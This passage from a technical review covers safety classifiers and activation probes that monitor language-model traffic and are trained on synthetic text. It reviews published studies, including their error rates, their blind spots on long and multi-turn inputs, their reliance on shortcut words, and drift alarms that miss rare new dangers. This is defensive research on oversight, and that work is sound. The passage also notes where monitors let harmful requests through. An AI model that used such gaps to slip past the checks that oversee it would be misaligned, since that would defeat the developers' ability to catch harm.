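4. Choose at least one whole kind of case, such as inner-ring cracks, and keep it out of training and tuning until the final test. During development, leave out other kinds in turn to see which designs cope best.
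5. Build the simulated training set. Compare it with the development set, one class at a time where labels allow, and put positives and negatives through the same processing. Make altered copies of real cases only after the division in step 2, as Townsend and colleagues did, so that no copy of a test case ends up in the training set.
6. Train the candidates, choose between them, set the threshold and calibrate the scores without using the test set.
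7. Run the chosen classifier on the test set once. Report sensitivity and the false-positive rate with their margins of error, and give separate results for the kinds held out in step 4.
8. Once the classifier is in use, audit a random sample of the cases it doesn't flag. Add these to the development data, and draw a new test set before testing the next version.

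## Safety classifiers trained on synthetic text

A safety classifier reads a language model's traffic and flags, for example, requests for help with a weapon or replies that could injure somebody. Companies that offer language models to the public have plenty of traffic but few labelled examples of the conversations they most want to catch, because dangerous requests are rare and users' conversations are private. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training also makes a model's bad replies rarer. Developers therefore often ask another language model to write the training examples.

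Synthetic text also lets developers change the rules quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic made the training data for classifiers that guard its Claude models. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse wrote queries for these categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each query. Another model filtered out refusals. The researchers then paraphrased and translated the text to make it more varied, and added a pool of harmless queries and replies. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and generate new data.

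The simulator here is the generating model together with its prompt. The developer sets p_sim(y) by choosing how many examples of each class to request, and p_sim(x|y) is the distribution of texts the model writes when prompted for that class. If the classes are the same size, the ideal classifier computes the probability that the model wrote a text in response to the "dangerous" prompt rather than the "harmless" one. This probability is useful only to the extent that users' dangerous and harmless messages differ in the same way as the generated ones. Developers can tune the simulator by rewriting the prompt, but probably no prompt would make a model write exactly as real users do.

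Labels on synthetic text are also less certain than labels in physics. A collision simulator records which particles it put into each jet, but generated text is labeled only by what the model was told to write, and a model told to write a dangerous request may write a harmless one.

### What an activation probe computes

A safety classifier can itself be a language model, but checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). An activation probe is far cheaper because it reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed.

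A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer. Let a_j be the list for token j at one chosen layer. A common design, the attention probe, learns two lists of the same length, q and v, and computes

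p = σ(Σ_j w_j (v·a_j)), with w_j = exp(q·a_j) / Σ_k exp(q·a_k)

The product v·a_j is a score for how strongly token j points to the class of interest. The weights w_j add up to 1 and determine how much each token counts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the weighted average into a probability. If three tokens have scores of 3, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 1.7 and the probability is 85%.

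This probe has only 16,384 learned parameters on Llama-3.3-70B, so it has to rely on distinctions the language model already makes. This may help it generalize from synthetic text to real text. But the model's activations also encode which words occur in a text, so a small probe can still learn a shortcut based on words.

### Telltale words

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations where a model's actions or replies could have serious consequences, such as conversations about medical or investment advice. When they simply prompted GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages it generated relied too much on particular words. A classifier trained on such data can learn to detect those words instead of the stakes, as an intrusion detector could learn the time-to-live values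 in the DARPA traffic.

The researchers therefore generated the data in stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject area and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class loses interest in its composting project.
2. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that were as similar as the situations allowed, with the same tone, language, style and approximate length.
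3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped messages with ratings from 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.
4. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only which words occur and how often, and removed the messages containing the most misleading of the words it relied on.

This produced about 8,000 messages in English, Hindi, German and French. The filter reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. McKenzie and colleagues report that a bag-of-words classifier is still 88.9% accurate on their training data. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" predict high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predict low stakes.

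Some of these words are legitimate clues, since messages about real emergencies use the word "emergency" more often than low-stakes messages do. "Whiskers" looks more like an artifact, presumably because GPT-4o tends to write about cats when asked for something unimportant. The finished probe still made mistakes of this kind. It flagged a harmless message about fetching a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes caused it to miss messages it should have flagged.

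However, the probe had learned more than vocabulary, because a classifier based on word statistics and trained on the same messages did much worse on the researchers' test sets.

Another way to keep a classifier from relying on telltale words is to generate many harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. If a dangerous topic appears in both classes, the classifier can't infer the label from the topic's name alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way on data generated from a constitution. Of the 1.26 million generated records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a specific rule, and 17% are ordinary harmless messages. But the test set of 10,451 records comes from the same process, so it can't show how real users' messages differ from the generated ones.

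### Testing on conversations the generator did not write

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six existing datasets with about 6,500 examples. Five contain natural text: chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. The sixth contains synthetic records of models using software tools. Typical lengths range from 23 to 804 tokens across the six datasets, compared with 99 in the generated data.

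The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, which is good for text so different from their training data. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. The probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation. The researchers conclude that the probe shouldn't be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using it as a first filter, with a false-positive rate of perhaps 20% to 40%, and sending uncertain cases to a stronger model.

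The test sets made the task easier in some respects. Half of the examples were high-stakes. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct at the 1% setting. The researchers also removed examples that GPT-4o found ambiguous, so the results don't cover the borderline cases that occur in real traffic.

GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o tends to label high-stakes. The researchers checked 20 examples from each dataset by hand. Their judgements agreed with GPT-4o's 87% of the time and with one another's only 78% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o was about as reliable as a human judge, but the labels still aren't accurate enough to measure a 1% false-positive rate precisely. If 2% of the examples labelled low-stakes were really high-stakes, a perfect detector would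 appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%. Label errors could therefore make the probe look either better or worse than it is.

The two datasets that played no part in development gave opposite results. The probes beat every language-model baseline except the largest on the prompts written to provoke harmful replies, but nearly every baseline beat them on the mental health posts, and the researchers don't know why. The probes' probabilities were also poorly calibrated on those posts. On most of the datasets, the probabilities were too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. A developer who set the threshold using synthetic data might therefore get a very different false-positive rate on real messages.

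McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on synthetic data and trained them further on real examples from the four datasets that had a development portion. Half of the examples were high-stakes. Training on only 32 examples improved performance considerably, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. When there were few real examples, these probes did much better than probes trained on real examples alone. The advantage was smaller with 256 examples.

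These 32 examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, so the experiment shows how much a developer gains when the target distribution is known. If one conversation in 1,000 in real traffic is high-stakes, finding 16 by random search would mean labelling about 16,000 conversations. A language model could do most of the labelling, as GPT-4o did here, so the cost might be acceptable.

### How much synthetic data a probe needs

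A developer without real examples has to decide how much text to generate and what kinds. Checkervarty (2026), an independent researcher, studied this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained activation probes on between 10 and 590 of these, with eight random draws at each size, and tested them on 14 distributions containing 6,462 conversations.

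To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k controls its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total gain. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

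To test whether instruction-following is harder to learn than the other two concepts, Checkervarty treated each test distribution as one kind of conversation and trained probes on examples of that kind alone. The half-gain size was then small for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind of conversation helped the probe on the others.

| Concept | Kinds | Half-gain size, same kind only | Increase when kinds are mixed | Transfer AUROC, generated text | Transfer AUROC, real text |
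|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 7 | about 1 time | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 7 | about 2 times | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 6 | 11 | about 5 times | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on high-stakes medical reports can mostly detect high-stakes chats too, so examples of one kind of high-stakes conversation are nearly enough to cover the others. But training a probe on needless refusals does little to help it detect answers that contradict a document, so a developer has to generate enough examples of every kind of instruction failure.

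The transfer AUROC in the table measures this directly, and a developer can calculate it without any deployment data:

1. List the K kinds of conversation that the concept covers.
2. Generate examples of both classes for each kind, and record the kind of every example.
3. Train a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the generated examples of the other kinds.
4. Repeat this for each kind and take the median, T.

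Checkervarty suggests estimating how many times more examples a mixed set needs as

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. If T is 0.5, one kind gives no information about the others and R is K. For instruction-following, the generated text gives T = 0.80 and R = 3, but the measured increase was about fivefold. The real text gives T = 0.59 and R = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured increase for 8 of 13 individual distributions on generated text and 12 of 14 on real text.

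The probes transferred better on generated text than on real text for all three concepts, perhaps because a single generator gives every kind of conversation a similar style. The test on generated text therefore overstated how well the probes would generalise, although it ranked the concepts correctly. It also covered only the kinds of conversation that the developer thought to list.

Adding more text from the same generator did not close the gap to real data. Probes trained on generated examples of the right kind levelled off at AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.96, while probes trained on real examples of that kind reached between 0.99 and 1.00. In one case, more generated data made the probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B generated examples from a prompt that described only the concept, the average AUROC for instruction-following fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. This drop is consistent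 with the extra examples fitting the probe more closely to the generator's version of the concept.

The largest improvements came from giving the generator information about the target distribution. Describing the kinds of test conversation to the generator raised the AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing examples from a particular distribution raised it by up to 0.23. Filtering the generated text for telltale words made no difference. Newer generators weren't reliably better. Llama-3.3-70B, the oldest of the four, produced the best probe for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies.

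The comparison with real text calls for caution because the "real" training examples came from the same sources as the test sets, some of which Checkervarty constructed. In two of the 14 distributions, for instance, one class contains refusals written from a template. A probe trained on examples from the same source can learn the template, which may partly explain its near-perfect score. The probes trained on generated text also had some help from real data, because Checkervarty used a labelled development set from the test sources to decide when to stop training. A developer without such a set might get worse results.

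The half-gain sizes are also uncertain. For a third of the curves, the intervals span more than a factor of ten. The greater need for instruction-following data is better established, since it also appeared with three other probed models and with real text. But the explanation is based on three concepts, and other researchers have not yet tested it.

### Diversity in generated examples

Generated examples can also be too similar to one another. Deshpande and colleagues studied this with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes:

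h ← h + λv

Here h is the list of activations, v is a direction associated with a concept such as flattery, and λ sets how strongly the model is pushed in that direction. The researchers steered a model towards four kinds of bad reply: toxic replies, flattery, invented facts, and answers unfaithful to a source document. They replaced the bad replies in existing training sets with the generated ones, kept the good replies, trained a detector, and tested it on the original test data.

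Pushing harder for the bad behaviour generally produced clearer examples of it but less varied text. For flattery and unfaithfulness, settings that produced clearer examples tended to give worse detectors, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.57. A detector trained only on blatant flattery may not recognise milder flattery. The correlation between detector performance and a combined measure of clarity, coherence and diversity was positive, but at most 0.49 in the main experiments. The measure can help a developer choose promising settings, but it can't replace a test on real examples.

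Steering beat ordinary prompting in only 41 of 136 configurations. The best steered version beat prompting on three of the four concepts, but this compares the best of 28 attempts with a single prompting run. Also, only the bad replies were replaced with synthetic ones, so the detector may have learned the generator's style instead of the bad behaviour. The same problem can arise when a classifier is trained on real recordings of healthy pumps and simulated recordings of cracks.

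### Measurements on production traffic

The most direct evidence about real users concerns false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that one version of their classifiers increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version, designed mainly for robustness, refused substantially more often. The harmless training examples came from contractors, not production data, so production traffic tested the classifiers on a new source of text.

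This measurement is informative even if the traffic is unlabeled. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, at most one of the 38 additional refusals is correct and at least 37 are false alarms. The figure could understate how often the classifier flags harmless messages, because it excludes those the guarded model would have refused anyway. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through.

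Kramár and colleagues describe in more detail which differences between training and use cause problems. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used their findings in developing the probes it has deployed. The harmless training data included user traffic from one Google product, with personal information removed, and some of the test data came from another product. Security experts collected and labelled the short harmful requests and similar harmless security questions. The conversations with several turns, both harmful and harmless, were synthetic.

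The table shows error rates for some of the methods. All the probes trained on short inputs except the one in the third row.

| Method | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short harmful inputs missed | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | Long harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
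| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

Performance fell most on long inputs. The ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short harmful inputs but 88% of long ones. Training on long inputs solved this but made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe that scores short windows of text separately and uses the highest score worked almost as well. A developer can therefore sometimes make up for a gap in training data by changing the classifier, if a test reveals the gap. Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included them.

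A single summary figure could have hidden the failure on long inputs. The researchers averaged the error rates, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable when nearly all traffic is harmless, but it gave the ordinary attention probe an error of 3.5%, not much worse than the 2.6% for the version with short windows.

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless messages users send. The probe with short windows flagged 0.7% of ordinary short inputs but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions made up a tenth of a product's traffic, the overall rate would be about 1.3%. At a company that uses the model mainly to defend networks, the rate could be close to 7%.

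Probes trained on the same data can also perform differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. A probe from another starting point often did much better on the test data. Choosing by validation error may therefore miss the best probe if the validation data differs from the target data, even when the validation data includes real traffic.

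### When traffic changes

Users find new uses for a model, and people who want to avoid detection change what they write in response to a classifier, so a developer needs a way to notice when the classifier's performance falls. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) estimate the probability that a safety classifier's verdict is wrong, using probes that read the classifier's internal state. They train separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

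The probes need labels at first, which a language model supplied by applying a written policy. They can then estimate errors in new traffic without labels, and the system raises an alarm if the number of likely errors stays unusually high. The probes can also correct individual verdicts. Across three classifiers and two datasets, these corrections caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed.

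To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training. They then added each category to a stream of recorded examples, gradually raising its share from zero to 30%. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the stream, but it also raised one in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. A simpler monitor that tracked the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes. It was slightly slower, typically raising an alarm at 13.4%, but it had no false alarms in 90 runs, so the more elaborate method wasn't clearly better.

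An alarm shows that something has changed, but repairing the probes still required labels. With a median of 600 labels per episode, the researchers restored performance to near its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. The system also missed some changes. When they added several categories one after another, two of the five sequences ended with a new category that never set off the alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels examples, so the developer doesn't find out whether the new traffic is harmful.

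All of these changes were artificial and large. A new kind of dangerous request might never exceed one in 1,000 messages, far below the share at which the alarms usually sounded. Monitoring without labels is better for noticing broad changes in use than for finding rare new dangers.

### Which view the evidence favours

These studies mostly support using real labelled data to determine what a classifier finally learns and how far to trust it. After training on 8,000 synthetic examples, McKenzie's probes improved with just 32 real ones. In Checkervarty's experiments, real examples improved probes beyond the level reached by adding more generated text. Tests on mental health posts and long inputs also revealed failures that tests on data like the training set would have missed.

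Classifiers trained only on synthetic text reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on very different datasets, and synthetic text remained useful alongside 256 real examples. Detailed prompts also improved the generated data considerably. Supporters of better simulation can cite these results, but the detailed prompts drew on knowledge of the test distributions, which developers of a new product may not have.

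The case for unlabelled data is harder to judge because none of these studies compares a probe trained on synthetic text with one adapted to unlabelled traffic by weighting or by matching features. Unlabelled production traffic is clearly useful for measuring false alarms when almost all of it is harmless, and Kramár's group used such traffic in training. Matching features would be risky when class frequencies differ between synthetic and real data. For example, a developer might generate equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages, while real traffic contains one dangerous message in thousands.

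A laboratory could settle much of this by training the same kind of classifier in three ways: on synthetic text alone, on synthetic text adapted to unlabelled traffic, and on synthetic text plus a stated number of labelled real conversations. It would have to test all three on the same sample of production traffic, drawn with known probabilities from both flagged and unflagged conversations. People should label the sample without seeing the classifiers' scores, and borderline cases should stay in. If the synthetic-only classifier performed as well as the others, that would be strong evidence for better simulation. If adaptation to unlabelled traffic closed the gap, labels would matter less than these studies suggest.

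The published results would need to include sensitivity as well as false alarms, at thresholds chosen before the test. The number of real positives matters most. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 43% from one of 55% takes about 270 positives per classifier if the classifiers are tested on separate cases, and usually fewer if they are tested on the same cases. The laboratory should report results separately for long inputs, multi-turn conversations and different languages, with the number of positives in each group. It could publish all of this without releasing users' messages or the details of its rules. Repeating the test a few months after deployment would show how long the results remain valid.
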